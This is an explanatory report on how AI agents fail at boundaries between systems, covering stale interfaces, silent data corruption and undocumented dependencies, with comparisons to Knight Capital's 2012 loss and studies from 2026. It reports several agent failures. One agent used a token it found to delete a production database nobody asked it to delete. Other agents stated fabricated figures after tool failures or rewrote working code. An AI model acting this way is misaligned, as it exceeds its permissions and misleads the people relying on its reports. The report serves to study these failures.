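# AI agent failures at the boundaries between systems

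## How an agent acts through other systems

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a goal by taking actions through software tools, over several steps. For example, it can issue a customer's refund, rather than just explain the shop's refund policy as a chatbot would. To do that, it depends on programs that other people built, such as payment services, order databases and login systems. Many of these programs are older than the agent and were designed for human clerks or ordinary software. They may be out of date, be wrong without any sign of it, or depend on something that nobody wrote down. A capable agent acting through them can therefore cause harm while following its instructions.

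### One refund, step by step

In a hypothetical example, a customer returns $80 headphones to an online shop and asks for a refund. The shop's agent runs on a model from an outside developer. An integrator, the organisation that connects a model to tools, data and permissions for a particular use, has linked the agent to the shop's order records and a payment service.

The model starts with a list of tools, which many agents receive through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting models to other software. The July 2026 version of the standard (Model Context Protocol, *Tools*, 2026) gives each tool a name, a description in ordinary language and an input schema, which is a formal list of the arguments the tool takes. A refund tool, for example, might be named "issue_refund", be described as "returns money to the customer's original payment method", and take an order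 number and an amount as arguments.

The model cannot see a tool's code, so it has to take the tool's description as true. The tool's maintainer is responsible for keeping the description accurate, and MCP has no built-in way to check it. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, compared 19,200 tool descriptions with their code and found a mismatch in 9.93%. They counted a tool as inconsistent if its code did something other than the described function or had any effect that the description left out. In their opening example, a weather lookup also stores the city the user asked about. An AI-based checker made the comparisons, so the exact figure depends on how accurate it was. *From Docs to Descriptions* (2026) similarly reports 3,449 cases across 10,831 servers (the programs that offer tools to agents) in which a parameter's explanation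 did not match the schema or the code.

After picking the refund tool, the model writes a tool call, a structured request to another program. The harness, the ordinary program around the model, extracts the tool's name and arguments, runs the operation and returns the result. Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes this loop for the company's Claude models. Anthropic runs a few tools itself, such as web search, but in the great majority of cases the firm that deploys the agent owns and runs the code.

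Before sending a call, a harness can check its form, such as whether the order number is present and the amount is a number. If an argument is missing, the harness can return an error, and the model will then try two or three times to correct the request, according to Anthropic's *Handle tool calls*. But checking the form cannot show whether "80" means dollars or cents. The integrator is responsible for the assumption that a well-formed call is also sensible. The Model Context Protocol recommends that a person always be able to refuse a call, but a shop that automates refunds to save staff time has a reason to leave that step out.

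The call carries a credential, a digital token that identifies the caller and its permissions. A valid credential shows that the agent may issue refunds, but not whether the shop owes this customer one or whether $8,000 is a plausible price for headphones. The shop granted the permission and is responsible for whether its limits are tight enough.

The payment service now records a refund against the order and moves the money. If its reply never arrives, the agent may try again. Retrying is harmless if the operation is idempotent, meaning that it has the same effect whether it runs once or five times. An MCP tool can be labeled as idempotent, but a Model Context Protocol (2026) blog post describes such labels as hints, which may be false and which the agent's software must not rely on unless it trusts the server. The team that runs the payment service should know what a repeated request does.

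When a result comes back, the harness passes it to the model. Anthropic's format has an optional error flag for the result, which the application has to set. If the payment service declines the refund and the harness forwards the refusal as plain text without the flag, the model has to infer the failure from the wording. Engineers call a failure loud if it produces an explicit error, and silent if it returns a well-formed, plausible but wrong result without one. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) describes the typical silent failure, in which the web status code is 200, meaning success, but the number returned is wrong.

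The model reads whatever has arrived and chooses its next step, which might be to tell the customer that the money is on its way. Here the model's developer also assumes that the model will notice a result that makes no sense.

### Boundaries and the assumptions that cross them

An integration boundary is any point where a request, result, permission or record passes between separately built systems. The refund crossed several such boundaries. Each one has an interface contract, which consists of the assumptions built into each system about what the other will accept, return and do, whether or not anyone wrote them down.

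The idea dates from at least 1971, when the computer scientist David Parnas argued that the connections between the parts of a program are the assumptions those parts make about one another, and that it is dangerous to think of them only as the data that passes between the parts. As acolyer (2016) summarises the argument in *Information distribution aspects of design methodology*, a programmer may change one part only in ways that violate none of the assumptions other parts make about it. The programmer may not know what those assumptions are. In a comment on that summary, a developer of Hadoop, a system for storing very large data sets, gave an example. Hadoop's file listings came out sorted, although nobody had decided that they should, and the team worried that other people's programs had come to rely on the order.

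Engineers also use "contract" in a narrower sense. Anthropic calls tool use a contract between an application and a model, meaning the available operations and the shape of their inputs and outputs. Shi and colleagues separate this syntactic interface from a tool's semantic contract, which covers when to use the tool, what its inputs mean and what effects it has. Software can check the syntactic interface automatically, but the semantic contract is much harder to check and is where most problems at boundaries occur.

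Ownership gets harder to trace when a boundary also divides two teams or firms. *Risk Architecture for AI-Native Engineering Teams* (2026) describes a case in which one team updates its model and the output becomes more variable, while the documented interface stays the same. This puts at risk another team's system that was built to expect exact, repeatable values, and an incident can end up with no clear owner and no route to a fix. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2026) expects similar difficulties between organisations as their agents start to interact.

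### Three kinds of boundary fault

| Fault | Definition | In the refund |
|---|---|---|
| Stale interface | An interface, a description of one or leftover code behind one that no longer matches the system in use | The tool's description gives amounts in dollars, but the payment service has switched to cents, so the customer gets 80 cents |
| Silent data corruption | Records or results that become wrong without any system reporting it | A nightly copying job drops a discount from the order record, and the agent refunds $100 for an $80 purchase |
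| Undocumented dependency | Something a system needs in order to work correctly that no one responsible for the change has on record | Clerks always looked for an earlier refund before issuing one, nobody recorded the habit, and the agent that replaces them pays some customers twice |

All three failures end with the wrong sum in a customer's account, but they need different repairs. Someone can correct a stale description in minutes once they know about it. If the data is corrupted, someone has to repair the copying job and then search for every affected record. If the cause is an undocumented dependency, nobody can see what to correct until someone works out what the clerks were doing.

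A stale interface can fail visibly. If the payment service renames "amount" to "value" and rejects the old name, the agent gets an error and nobody loses money. An old price left in temporary storage counts here as silent data corruption rather than a stale interface, because the interface still works as described and only the value is wrong.

All of these faults can occur without an attacker. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that someone may write a misleading tool description on purpose, but developers create the same mismatch whenever they change a tool's code without updating its description.

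### Parts that break and parts that combine badly

Some accidents at the boundaries between systems happen because one of the systems is faulty. NASA's investigators traced the loss of the Mars Climate Orbiter to a ground software file that supplied thruster data in English units. The interface documentation required metric units, and the engineers who modelled the trajectory assumed the data was metric.

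In *Engineering a Safer World*, Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, describes the loss of the Mars Polar Lander. When the landing legs unfolded during the descent, they generated spurious signals, as expected. The onboard software treated these signals as a landing, because its engineers had been told that was what such signals meant. It shut down the engines, and the craft crashed. A component fails when it does not perform its intended function, so neither the legs nor the software failed. Leveson calls this a component interaction accident, as opposed to a component failure accident. More reliable legs would not have saved the lander, because the designers had not accounted for how the legs and the software would interact.

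The same thing can happen to the refund. The harness is designed to repeat any call that gets no answer within ten seconds, and the payment service is designed to treat every request as a new refund. When the service is slow to answer, the customer gets more than one refund and receives $160 in total. Each team could test its own part thoroughly and find nothing wrong.

The sociologist Charles Perrow made accidents of this general kind famous in the 1980s, but he traced them to parts that fail and whose failures then interact. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) add in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* that parts can also interact unsafely when they are all working properly. If so, safety is a property of the whole system, so it is less obvious who should have to demonstrate it.

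### A claim to test, and its rival

The central claim on this subject is that much of the harm from capable agents arises at the boundaries between systems. Ghosh, Simkin and colleagues (2025), from the chip company NVIDIA and the security firm Lakera, make a version of this claim in *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems*. They argue that safety is not merely a fixed attribute of a model but also emerges from how models, tools, data and the software that coordinates them interact. *The Auton Agentic AI Framework* (2026) names the mismatch between free-form model output and rigid business systems as the main obstacle to companies' adoption of agents, ahead of model capability. Neither paper measures its claim, and an obstacle to adoption is not the same as a source of harm. Shah, Morovati and colleagues (2026) come closer to evidence in *Characterizing Faults in Agentic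 AI*, which traces many faults in agent software to mismatched data formats and changed dependencies, though a fault that stops a program from installing is very different from a harmful action.

Researchers can test the claim. If it is right, a more capable model in the same surroundings should still make many of the same serious mistakes, and fixing the interface should prevent them without any change to the model.

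The rival view is that the main problem is the model's own judgement. A sensible clerk who saw a refund of 80 cents for $80 headphones would stop and ask. On this view, an agent that carries on has judged badly, however poor the tool's description is. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) describes agents that respond to a tool failure by asserting a specific answer they never obtained. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) classifies failures among cooperating agents and attributes several of them to the model alone. In one, an agent declares a document unavailable without contacting another agent that has it.

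In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) ran 1,920 trials with six models and introduced a tool fault in most of them. The agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of trials when the tool returned an explicit error, but in only 58.8% when it returned a plausible wrong value. They also reported problems in 26.8% of trials with no introduced fault, so the wrong value may not have caused all of the reports in that 58.8%. Telling the agents to check each result did not improve detection. None of the six was a leading model by the time the study appeared, and stronger models may do better.

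The two views of where the fault lies are hard to separate in practice, because changing either the agent's behavior or the system around it may prevent the same wrong answer. In the tests in *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, agents warned about a suspect value still answered wrongly 70.1% of the time. A short prompt that allowed the answer "cannot be determined" cut this to 18.2%, which suggests that the models' readiness to give a number was part of the problem. With a harness that withheld the value, 1.7% of answers were wrong.

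### Why the comparison cases come from finance

Agents that move money are new, and there is little public record of their failures. Finance has a longer record of software failures, since trading firms and banks have for decades let software act without a person approving each step. meelod's *Useful Is Not Governable* describes one at the trading firm Knight Capital on August 1, 2012, when a botched deployment activated defective code in the firm's order router. The router generated millions of trades in about 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million.

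Financial firms also keep old systems running and connect new ones to them. The consultancy Deloitte warns that banks that add AI on top of their existing systems inherit those systems' weaknesses. Deloitte sells advice on such projects, but its warning is plausible regardless.

Financial cases also tend to be well documented. Regulators can demand documents and testimony, and when they penalise a firm they often publish detailed findings, as the US Securities and Exchange Commission did with Knight in 2013. Most of the disasters in these records involved no AI, so nobody can use them to estimate how often agents will fail. They are still useful against the rival claim, because a model's poor judgement cannot explain a loss that involved no model.

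## Stale interfaces and leftover code

An interface goes stale when someone changes one side of a boundary and the other side stays the same. The change is usually deliberate and often an improvement. For example, a payment firm might give a confusing parameter a clearer name and update its own website, but forget the refund agents its customers run. Interface drift is the general term for changes to an interface after the agent that uses it was built or tested.

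### How an interface goes stale

A renamed parameter is the easiest change to notice, since a strict service will return an error. Retired functions are harder to spot. A team that stops using a function often leaves its code in place because deleting it takes work and might break something. Other programs can then still call it. A team may also reuse a flag, a yes-or-no field in a message that switches on some behavior, to avoid changing the message format. Any program that still uses the flag's old meaning will accept the message and run the old behavior without an error.

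Companies also leave old endpoints running. An endpoint is an address where a service accepts requests from other programs. An AI agent used an old endpoint at the cloud hosting company Railway to delete a customer's production database. Customers had 48 hours to undo a deletion made through Railway's dashboard, but the old endpoint deleted data immediately, according to Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The agent's judgement was also at fault, because nobody had told it to delete anything and it used an access token it had found on the customer's machine. Railway recovered the data and added the 48-hour delay to the endpoint.

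Documentation falls behind in the same way. Coding agents start each session by reading a project's instruction file, which explains how to build and test the project and which conventions to follow. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (Xu and Wu, 2026) cites a survey of 441 company repositories in which developers had never modified 73.8% of these files after first saving them. *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues, 2026) cites another survey, in which a checker flagged possibly outdated references in 23.0% of 356 repositories. Tool descriptions have the same problem. Shi and colleagues found that about a tenth of them did not match their tools' code, and that 775 of 2,214 servers (35%) had at least one such tool.

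An agent's own memory can also be stale. Some agents store tool calls that worked in the past and reuse them, but these records become invalid when a service changes its interface. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) warns that developers rarely build in a check for this.

Automatic monitoring is of limited help because most changes in the outside world do not matter to a given agent. *Skill Drift Is Contract Violation* (Fan, Tian et al., 2026) examines skills, which are written procedures that agents reuse for jobs such as deploying a service. It lists eight kinds of change that can break a skill, including moved web addresses, new version numbers, renamed data fields and new login methods. An outdated version number is harmless in a comment but may break the procedure in an installation command. A monitor that tested every address and version number raised false alarms in 40% of the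 cases where nothing relevant had changed. The paper's own tool first identifies which values the procedure depends on. It raised no false alarms in 599 cases with no relevant change, but it caught only 76% of the known changes even with the best model tested.

### Knight Capital, August 1, 2012

At Knight Capital, a retired function, a reused flag and an incomplete update caused one of the best-known software losses in finance. The main official account is the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC)'s *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013). Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings, and the SEC wrote the order to establish breaches of its rules rather than to explain the accident in full.

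Knight handled about 10% of all trading in US-listed shares at the time. Its order router, SMARS, received "parent" orders from other parts of Knight's trading platform and split them into smaller "child" orders, which it sent to exchanges and other trading venues. One of the router's older functions, Power Peg, used a counter to add up the shares already traded for each parent order, and stopped when the order was full.

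Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its live servers, where other code could still call it. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to an earlier point in the router's code so that another application could use it. The move disconnected the counter from Power Peg, but nobody found out because Knight did not retest Power Peg afterward. If a customer wanted 1,000 shares and the router bought them 100 at a time, Power Peg would have stopped after ten purchases before the move, but afterward it would have kept buying for as long as it ran.

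For seven years this did no harm, because nothing triggered Power Peg. Then the New York Stock Exchange announced that the Retail Liquidity Program, a program for small investors' orders, would start on August 1, 2012. Knight wrote new router code for the program, meant to replace Power Peg, and reused the flag that had once switched Power Peg on. Once the new code replaced the old, the flag would start only the new function.

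Staff began installing the new code on July 27, a few servers at a time, and a technician missed one of the eight. Knight did not have a second technician check the work, and no written procedure required it. On seven servers, the same flag now started the new retail function, but on the eighth it started Power Peg, which no longer had a working counter.

The first sign of trouble came at about 8:01 a.m. on August 1. When the router processed some orders for pre-market trading, an internal system began sending emails that named SMARS and gave the error "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 of them to a group of Knight staff before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, staff generally did not read them as they came in, and nobody acted on them. The system reported the error, but not to anyone whose job was to respond to it.

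When the market opened, seven servers handled the retail orders correctly. The eighth sent child orders continuously, regardless of how many shares it had already traded. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that the parent orders were full, but it did not pass this information to the router. In about 45 minutes, the router turned 212 parent orders into over 4 million trades in 154 stocks, for more than 397 million shares. Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and sold about $3.15 billion of others it did not own. It lost more than $460 million. The malfunction also affected other investors, as the price moved by more than 10% in 37 of the stocks while Knight accounted for over half of the trading.

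Most of Knight's controls checked orders before they reached SMARS, the router where the fault was. No control compared the orders leaving SMARS with those entering it, which would have shown millions coming out for 212 going in. One control limited an order's price to within 9.5% of the best price in the market, but it would not have stopped wrong orders at ordinary prices. It also did not apply to orders that Knight received before the market opened for the opening auction, which included these 212.

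The unwanted shares collected in Knight's 33 Account, which held trades that its systems could not match to an open order. Knight had set a $2 million limit on this account but had not linked the limit to any automatic control that could stop new orders. Senior staff saw the account growing on a monitoring screen when the market opened. The screen gave no automatic warnings, did not show the limits and fell behind when trading was heavy. Because the account held positions from several sources, staff could not quickly tell where the unwanted shares came from. Knight already had automatic shutdowns for some strategies in one of its trading groups, so it knew how to build such a control.

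Knight also had no procedures for responding to an incident like this. It relied on its technology team to find the fault while the router kept trading. In one attempt to fix it, the team uninstalled the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly. The team presumably suspected the new code, and undoing the latest change is a common response when a system fails after an update. But those servers still had Power Peg. With the new code gone, the flag went back to its old meaning, and incoming orders started Power Peg there as well.

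The SEC concluded that a simple double-check of the installation could have found the missed server, and that a retest in 2005 could have revealed the broken counter. Including the emails in Knight's monitoring could also have prevented the loss. These measures were chosen with hindsight, but Knight had already had a warning. In October 2011 it used test data for a weekend disaster exercise, and one of its trading desks was still using that data to generate prices when the market opened on Monday. Knight lost nearly $7.5 million. It then restricted that system's hours, made the system stop quoting prices after a trade, and added a check of the test data to a checklist. It did not consider whether other systems could send wrong orders for other reasons.

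Knight paid a $12 million penalty in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the market access rule, which requires brokers to control the risks of their access to markets.

No AI model was involved. If an agent had submitted the retail orders, it could have set the flag exactly as the current instructions required, and nothing in the request would have shown that one server in eight would treat it differently.

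### Tool calls under interface drift

A model that chooses tools can at least try to adapt when their descriptions change. Chattopadhyay, Halder and Roy (2026), in *Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift*, measured how well models do this. They took standard tests in which a model picks a tool and fills in its arguments, and changed the interfaces but not what the tools did. They renamed parameters, added outdated examples with old field names to the descriptions, and added distractor tools with descriptions that overlapped the right tool's.

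Their main model was Qwen3.5-9B, a small model that anyone can download. On 300 tasks in which it had to work out the right call from a conversation, its accuracy changed as follows:

| Change to the interface | Before the change | After the change | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outdated examples in the description | 76.0% | 74.7% | 81.3% |
| Renamed or reordered parameters | 76.7% | 76.0% | 83.0% |
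| One distractor tool | 75.7% | 71.0% | 81.7% |
| All of these together | 76.3% | 71.3% | 81.3% |

The first two changes lowered the model's score by two to four answers out of 300, about as much as its score on the unchanged interface varied between runs. The distractor caused nearly all of the drop. An old tool left on the list next to its replacement is likely to act as a distractor.

The repair happens while the agent is running and needs no retraining. A program checks each call against the tool's current schema. If the call is invalid, the model receives a list of the errors and one more attempt. If the model didn't name a tool, it first has to choose one from the list of tools. On a second test of 200 tasks with heavier drift, repair raised accuracy from 58.0% to 80.5%. Drift had made 45 previously correct answers wrong in that test, and repair recovered 33 of them. On the first test,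 it recovered 19 of 22. Repair did not turn any right answers into wrong ones in either test.

Asking the model again without the list of errors raised accuracy by only one or two percentage points. But part of the improvement from repair was unrelated to drift. Of the 29 answers that repair corrected on the first test, the model had already got 10 wrong on the original interface, which is why accuracy was higher after repair than before the interface changed.

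Repair depends on detecting the mistakes. Of the 67 answers that drift spoiled across both tests, 65 were invalid or incomplete calls, which the checker could detect. Only two were well-formed calls with wrong values, partly because the experiment didn't change what the tools did, so a call that fitted the new schema was usually correct. The checker would have missed both the refund example's switch from dollars to cents and Knight's reused flag.

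Llama-4-Scout improved only from 63.5% to 66.5% with repair on the 200-task test, mainly because it often failed to name a tool. GPT-4o-mini lost little to drift, falling from 86.5% to 84.0%. This suggests that such drift matters less for stronger models, and all the models in the study are far weaker than the leading ones of late 2026. Chattopadhyay and colleagues designed the changes themselves and compared them with 11 real ones announced by the software firms Notion and Stripe. Six of the real changes matched directly, three were similar and two were larger redesigns that the experiment did not cover.

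### Repairs that pass the check and are wrong

Some updates change the result of a call without changing its form. In *Accepted but Wrong*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built tasks from 60 documented changes between versions of Python, Node.js and SQLite. In 34 of the 66 affected tasks, the update causes an explicit error. In 25, every call still succeeds but the result is different. In the other seven, none of the available repairs is correct, so the right response is to stop.

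| What changed in the update | Effect on a program written for the old version | Error? |
|---|---|---|
| Python removed a module called "imp" | The program cannot load it | Yes |
| Python restricted the values that can seed its random number generator | The generator rejects a value it used to accept | Yes |
| Python prints certain named values differently | A report contains "3" instead of "Priority.HIGH" | No |
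| Python's sum function became more accurate | New totals no longer match the totals stored in a ledger | No |
| Node.js made a memory setting eight times larger | The program splits its uploads into different pieces | No |

Removing or restricting something tends to produce an error, but changing its behavior under the same name usually produces none, even when the new behavior is better, as with the more accurate sum.

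Chen and colleagues then studied what happens when a model repairs the old program. A release check ran the repaired program on sample inputs and accepted or rejected it, and hidden tests showed whether the repair was correct. In the main experiments, each repair was a choice among prepared code fragments, so the researchers could run every possible repair and count the wrong ones the check accepted.

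With typical inputs, the check accepted 41.0% of the wrong repairs. In 18 of the test's 52 tasks, it would also have accepted the old program unrepaired. The sum function was one of these, because the typical inputs did not reveal the difference. The researchers then added a single edge input, written from the release notes to trigger the documented change. The share of wrong repairs accepted fell to 6.5%, and the check still rejected only 1.0% of the correct ones.

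A change that causes an explicit error can still lead to a wrong repair that goes undetected. The check with typical inputs accepted 29.7% of the wrong repairs for such changes, compared with 57.1% for silent changes. A model can get rid of the error by writing a program that runs but returns the wrong result, and Kraishan's trials showed that agents are much less likely to notice a silent failure like this than an explicit error.

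Four models each made 456 attempts at these repairs. With typical inputs, the check accepted 98 wrong repairs from Qwen3-8B, the weakest model, and 22 from the strongest, GPT-5.6-luna, a low-cost OpenAI model. The edge input reduced these counts to 24 and 7.

In a further experiment, the models wrote whole programs instead of choosing fragments. Among wrong programs that ran without an error, the edge input cut the share accepted from 51.7% to 11.4% for the open-weight model gpt-oss-20b, but only from 71.3% to 48.1% for GPT-5.6-luna. GPT-5.6-luna wrote only 23 such programs, so its figures are rough, but they suggest that a stronger model's rarer mistakes may be harder to catch.

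The 41.0% figure depends on which wrong repairs are available, so it is not a general rate at which bad repairs go undetected. It fell to 27.8% when the researchers added many more code fragments, most of them obviously wrong. The study also did not include web services, which many business agents rely on.

Because the same researchers wrote both the edge inputs and the hidden tests, they also asked a model that could see only the release notes and the visible requirements to write up to three inputs per task. With these inputs, the check accepted 7.0% of the wrong repairs, nearly as good a result as with the researchers' own inputs. The share rose to 15.7% when they kept only the inputs for which the model judged that the old output was still required, because the model tended to exclude the inputs that revealed the change. It could write a useful test from the release notes, but was less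 reliable at judging which parts of the old interface contract still applied.

### Outdated documents as instructions

Agents may also follow an outdated document even when they can see that it is wrong. Xu and Wu built 40 small Python projects in which the existing code used one convention and the instruction file prescribed another. In one, the code recorded its messages with a logging tool, but the file's instructions were still to print them. Two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code (running Claude Sonnet 5.5) and OpenAI's Codex CLI (running GPT-6 Sol), then added a feature to each project.

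The agents followed the outdated file in 90.1% of their choices. Claude Code pointed out the conflict in 79 of 80 runs but usually followed the file anyway. Codex CLI mentioned it in only two of 80. In 20 runs, Codex CLI rewrote working code to fit the file, which broke the project's original tests in 17 of them.

Xu and Wu trace this to how the agents receive the two sources. The harness passes the instruction file to the model as an instruction and the code as tool output. Developers train models to rank instructions above tool output so that an attacker cannot take over an agent by hiding commands in a web page. The same training leads models to give outdated instructions priority over the current code.

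To test this explanation, Xu and Wu added one sentence to the user's instruction file, telling the agent to follow the existing code wherever it disagreed with the documentation. The share of choices that matched the code rose from 4.2% to 91.4%, and the rewrites stopped. The models were the same in both conditions, so much of the problem was in what the agents had been told about which source to trust. But the added sentence helps only if the code is up to date, and on Knight's eighth server it was not.

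Some of these conventions affect how code handles money. Xu and Wu describe an earlier study by Mohammadi and colleagues in which agents followed an outdated rule calling for floating-point numbers, which cannot represent many decimal amounts exactly, even though the existing code stored amounts as whole cents. Claude Code did better in Xu and Wu's own experiment, following the file in fewer than half of its choices about money.

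An outdated instruction can also interfere with an agent's checks on its own work. Mehtiyev and colleagues tested three real outdated instructions in 732 runs with two models. One was a command for testing pyflow, a program that analyses code. The developers had moved the tests to another folder in July 2026, so the command no longer ran any tests. Agents used the command in 78 of the 80 runs that included the outdated version.

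The agents often did not get a clear error because, to keep the output short, they passed it through a second program that shows only the last few lines. The second program worked, so the system reported success even when the original command had failed. In 19 of Claude Sonnet 5.5's 40 runs, the first check of the repaired code tested nothing.

The consequences were small. The output still contained a message that no tests had run, and the agents generally recovered within a few steps and fixed the bug. With the outdated command, Claude Sonnet 5.5 made roughly two more tool calls per run, a third more than with a correct one. But none of the agents corrected the instruction file, so the next agent would run into the same problem. An evaluation that measured only whether the bug was fixed would have missed this problem.

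The other two instructions had less effect. Agents followed an outdated procedure for adding a component in about two thirds of runs. They never went to an outdated code location, because their tasks did not require it. A stale instruction can remain in a file without causing harm until a task requires it, much as Power Peg remained on Knight's servers.

Tests can catch such errors before they cause harm. *Codified Context* (2026) describes a project in which an outdated specification led an agent to connect new damage calculations to a part of the combat system that the developers had replaced. The code looked correct, and the developers found the mistake only when they tested it.

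The effects can reach customers. Amazon's retail website had four high-severity incidents in one week in early 2026, as Roytburg (2026) reported in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* for Fortune. One lasted six hours and kept shoppers from checking out or seeing prices. Amazon confirmed that in one of the recent incidents an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki.

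Accounts differ on how much AI contributed to the outages overall. The Financial Times reported that an internal Amazon document originally listed AI-assisted changes as a factor in a series of incidents since the third quarter of the previous year, and that someone removed the reference before a meeting about them. Amazon says only one of the incidents discussed at the meeting involved AI tools and none involved AI-written code. It attributes the incident involving AI tools to a user error that its systems allowed to have a broader impact than it should have, and says the cause was unrelated to AI.

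Amazon has an interest in playing down the role of its AI tools, but even Amazon acknowledges that an agent treated a stale document as current and an engineer accepted its advice. The company's statement does not identify the incident, so the six-hour outage may have had a different cause. Unlike the agents in the experiments, this one only gave advice, and a person took the action. Having a person make the final decision did not prevent the error, perhaps because the engineer could not easily tell that the advice came from an old page. Amazon says it has since updated its internal guidance.

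## Silent data corruption

Hardware engineers use the term "silent data corruption" when a chip occasionally calculates or stores a wrong value without signalling a fault. Here it covers wrong data from any cause, including software that runs exactly as written.

### Wrong results in the right format

Suppose the shop's refund agent looks up everything a customer bought in November before deciding on a refund. It could get a well-formed but wrong result in several ways:

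| Fault | What happens | Why the result looks right |
|---|---|---|
| Ignored filter | The database does not recognise the customer filter, skips it and returns everyone's orders | The list contains real orders in the usual format |
| Truncated page | The database sends 50 orders at a time, and the agent reads only the first 50 | Each of the 50 orders is complete |
| Cached value | The agent gets a copy from that morning, before the customer cancelled an order | The copy was correct a few hours ago |
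| Dropped record | A nightly copying job skips names with accented letters | Nothing marks the place where an order should be |
| Unsaved write | The payment service confirms a refund, then crashes before saving it | The agent has a success message and a reference number |

In most of these cases the individual records are genuine, but the list contains the wrong set of them. The agent needs to compare the list with something else, such as a total from another system, because examining each order more carefully would not reveal the problem. Silent failures also occur in public web services, where checking an invariant (a property that must hold if the system is working correctly) can catch some of them.

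### How often agents notice

Kraishan ran 1,920 trials to measure how often agents notice such results without help. The 24 tasks came from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, a standard test of tool use, and used simulated systems for jobs such as travel booking, share trading and file management. In four fifths of the trials, a program between the agent and its tools was set to introduce a single fault. Some agents never called the affected tool, which left 1,694 trials to analyse.

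| Condition | What the agent received | Agent treated it as a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Timeout | An error | 91.6% |
| Missing tool | An error | 91.2% |
| Renamed parameter | An error | 91.2% |
| Wrong value | A plausible result with no error | 58.8% |
| No fault, call succeeded | A correct result | 26.8% |

To produce wrong values, the program changed a number by 20 to 60 percent, dropped an item from a list or replaced a field. The three explicit errors call for different responses, since an agent can retry after a timeout but has to work around a missing tool. Agents still noticed all three about equally often, so the error message itself seems to be why they noticed these errors more often than wrong values. Timing does not explain the difference, because timeouts and wrong values both typically occurred at the agent's second step.

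The measure of whether agents noticed faults is imperfect. A separate model read what the agent wrote after each result, without knowing whether there had been a fault, and judged whether the agent had treated the result as a problem. This model agreed with a human reader in 86% of the 92 trials that both assessed. An agent that noticed a problem without mentioning it was counted as having missed it. Some of the wrong values may also have been impossible to spot from what the agent had seen, so a detection rate of 100% was probably not achievable.

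Kraishan paired three reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they act, with the study's three standard models, each from the same family as its partner. Across 450 matched pairs of trials with a fault of any kind, the reasoning models noticed the fault 9.3 percentage points less often but changed their next action 10.4 points more often. They were no better at completing the task. The gap in noticing was 16.6 points for Qwen, 6.2 for Claude and 4.0 for DeepSeek, and the DeepSeek difference could easily be due to chance. Kraishan suggests that the extra reasoning helps a model more with thinking of another plan than with checking a result. Three pairs are too few to establish this for reasoning models in general.

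Kraishan measured the damage from each fault by comparing the simulated system's final state with its state after a fault-free run by the same model. But agents vary from run to run, and even two fault-free runs matched only 63.3% of the time. The match rate was 60.4% after a wrong value, 59.6% after a timeout and 59.2% after a renamed parameter, all within normal variation. Only a missing tool clearly lowered the rate, to 39.9%. Without the fault-free baseline, each of the four faults would have appeared to spoil about 40% of tasks or more.

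Wrong values can cause harm that the 60.4% does not reflect. The fault changed only what the agent read, not the underlying records, so an agent that told a customer the wrong balance would still match the fault-free run. Wrong values can also lead an agent to change the records, as when a refund agent reads a wrong price and pays out that amount.

The six models were Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3, plus the reasoning version or counterpart of each. They were roughly one to two years old when the study appeared in October 2026. Even a newer model cannot detect a missing order if nothing in its input suggests the order exists.

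### Partial data and outright refusals

An agent that misses a fault may give a wrong answer. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, from November 2026, examined this in 2,100 runs with four models. The agents used real files, databases and a local web server to complete 30 tasks with known answers. They answered correctly in 45.6% of runs and stated a wrong answer as fact in 17.3%. In the other 37.1%, they reported that they could not get the data or gave no result.

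The kind of fault made a large difference:

| What the tool returned | Correct | Wrong, stated as fact | Reported failure or no result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of the data, with no error | 39.5% | 38.3% | 22.2% |
| A demand for a login | 33.3% | 13.2% | 53.4% |
| "Permission denied" | 6.6% | 15.3% | 78.1% |

In one case, a file tool returned only half the rows of a sales table. The agent added them up and reported total revenue of $32,000, when the true figure was $48,750. With half the rows, the agent could do what the user asked and get a number that looked reasonable. If the tool had refused the request, the agent would have had nothing to add up and would have had to find another source, admit failure or invent a number.

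The researchers call both kinds of wrong answer fabrication, but the word fits an invented number better than a correct sum of incomplete data. The two also need different remedies. Telling the agents never to state a value they had not obtained from a tool cut wrong answers after "permission denied" from 15% to 6%. After partial data, the rate went from 38% to 40%, presumably because adding up the values a tool had returned already seemed to comply with the instruction.

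The faults in the table also differed in other ways, such as which tool they affected, so the researchers ran another experiment that kept the tool and the moment of failure the same and varied only what the tool returned. The agents gave wrong answers in 35.2% of runs with partial data, 19.8% with a valid but empty result and 16.0% with a refusal. For DeepSeek-V4, a reasoning model, the rates were 25% with partial data and zero with a refusal. For the small model Llama-3.1-8B, they were 37% and 33%, so it often invented an answer even when the tool returned no data.

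Agents that repeated a visibly failing call three or more times gave wrong answers in 7.0% of runs, compared with 20.7% for those that repeated it at most once. In 554 of the 609 runs with partial or malformed data, the agent asked for the data again no more than once. The researchers call this silent ingestion: the agent accepts faulty data on first sight and builds on it. Too few agents asked again to show whether doing so would have helped.

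In this study, wrong answers rose from 17.3% to 25.6% overall, and from 38% to 52% after partial data, when the researchers stopped the agents from reasoning before they acted. This seems to conflict with Kraishan's finding, but *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* compared the same agents with and without reasoning, whereas Kraishan compared separately trained models, all instructed to work step by step. Some written reasoning may help an agent notice that a result looks incomplete, even if training a model to reason for longer does not.

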